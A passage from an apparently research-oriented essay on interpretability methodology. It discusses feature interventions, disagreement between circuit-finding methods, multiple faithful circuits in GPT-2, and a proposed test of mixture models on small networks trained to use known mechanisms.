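Cho and colleagues then tested whether the features mattered by strengthening or weakening the five or ten most important features of a typical answer from each cluster and measuring how the logits of that cluster's answers changed. The rank correlation between the strength of the intervention and the change was 0.20 to 0.35, depending on the settings, compared with −0.13 to 0.05 for clusters based only on meaning. Including the mechanism therefore helped to identify features that affect the answers, but the effect was modest. They measured only the target cluster, so the result doesn't show whether answers in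 other clusters changed too. Cho and colleagues add that a successful intervention doesn't prove that only those features could produce the effect.

### Circuits that disagree

A circuit is a useful check on a class only if researchers can identify it reliably. Li and Subramani used two scoring methods to find circuits for six tasks in five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks. A researcher who used one method for class A and the other for class B could therefore find very different circuits even if both classes used the same mechanism.

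The result also depends on the size of the components. When Li and Subramani built circuits from attention heads and whole layers of neurons, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. The difference was 5.4 points with their other scoring method. Circuits like these would usually fail the requirement that other answers survive.

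Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task but varied greatly between examples. Only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's examples. This variation could be noise, but we would also expect it if the model used different heuristics for different problems.

Several circuits may also explain the same behaviour equally well. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". After finding one circuit, they penalised the search for reusing its connections. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With the rest of the model disabled, each circuit chose the right name over the wrong one every time. They then found 20 circuits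 that performed well.

The full model may not rely on a circuit that can do a task alone. When Chen and colleagues disabled the first circuit and kept everything else, GPT-2 chose the right name only 46% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Yet the remaining network contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, missing only the 96 it shared with the first. Either those 96 connections were essential to the second circuit, or the rest of the network interfered with it.

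Researchers can guard against some of these problems by using the same method for both classes and repeating the circuit search on random halves of each class. The circuits should differ more between classes than within them. But this comparison can't show which of several equally faithful circuits the model uses.

### Planting the mechanisms

A more convincing test would start with networks whose mechanisms researchers already know. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) came close in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, where they trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through a series of rearrangements. Each model learned one of two mechanisms. One combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on. The other first computed whether the number of swaps was even or odd (the parity), then used a similar process to narrow down the remaining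 possible orders.

The models' mistakes distinguished the mechanisms. As the series got longer, models with the parity mechanism began to give wrong orders while still getting the parity right. In the other models, order and parity errors began at the same length. Evidence from inside the models supported this division. But right-or-wrong scoring would have hidden much of the difference, because it doesn't record whether a wrong order has the right parity.

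The researchers could also influence which mechanism a model learned. First training a new model to predict parity led it to the parity mechanism, while first training it on artificial texts led it to the other. Li and colleagues warn that the patterns they looked for are necessary but not sufficient evidence of each mechanism, so even these labels are somewhat uncertain.

As an illustration, researchers could use such networks to test a mixture model:

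1. Train 400 small networks from different starting values, with 200 steered towards each mechanism, and check the mechanisms by patching.
2. Choose problems on which the two groups have the same average accuracy and still make mistakes.
3. Fit mixture models with different numbers of classes to the right and wrong answers alone.
4. Compare each network's most probable class with its known mechanism.
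5. Repeat the procedure many times with 400 networks that all use the same mechanism, and count how often the model finds more than one class.

With two equal groups, random classification would agree with the known mechanisms about half the time. But perfect agreement may be impossible. Suppose one mechanism gives 80% accuracy on half of the problems and 60% on the rest, and the other does the reverse. Even an analyst who knew these rates could classify only about 84% of the networks correctly from their answers to 20 problems, or 98% from their answers to 80. Researchers should compare the mixture model's agreement with this maximum.

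| Two mechanisms | One mechanism | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Classes match the mechanisms | Usually one class | The method works for these mechanisms and problems |
| Classes match the mechanisms | Often several classes | It can detect mechanisms, but finding classes doesn't establish that there are several |
| Classes don't match | Often several classes | The classes reflect something else, such as unequal discrimination |
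| One class | Usually one class | The mechanisms produce similar mistakes, or there are too few networks or problems |

This would be a harder test than Rost's simulations because researchers wouldn't generate the answers from the same formula they fit to them. The networks could differ in ability, and the problems could differ in discrimination, in ways nobody had specified. Researchers could also train some networks for longer than others to see whether a skewed distribution of ability creates false classes.

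Success with these networks wouldn't guarantee success with a large language model, which may combine several mechanisms on every problem. Researchers could also test how the method handles combined mechanisms by training another 200 networks to use both at once and checking whether the mixture model assigns them to a separate class.
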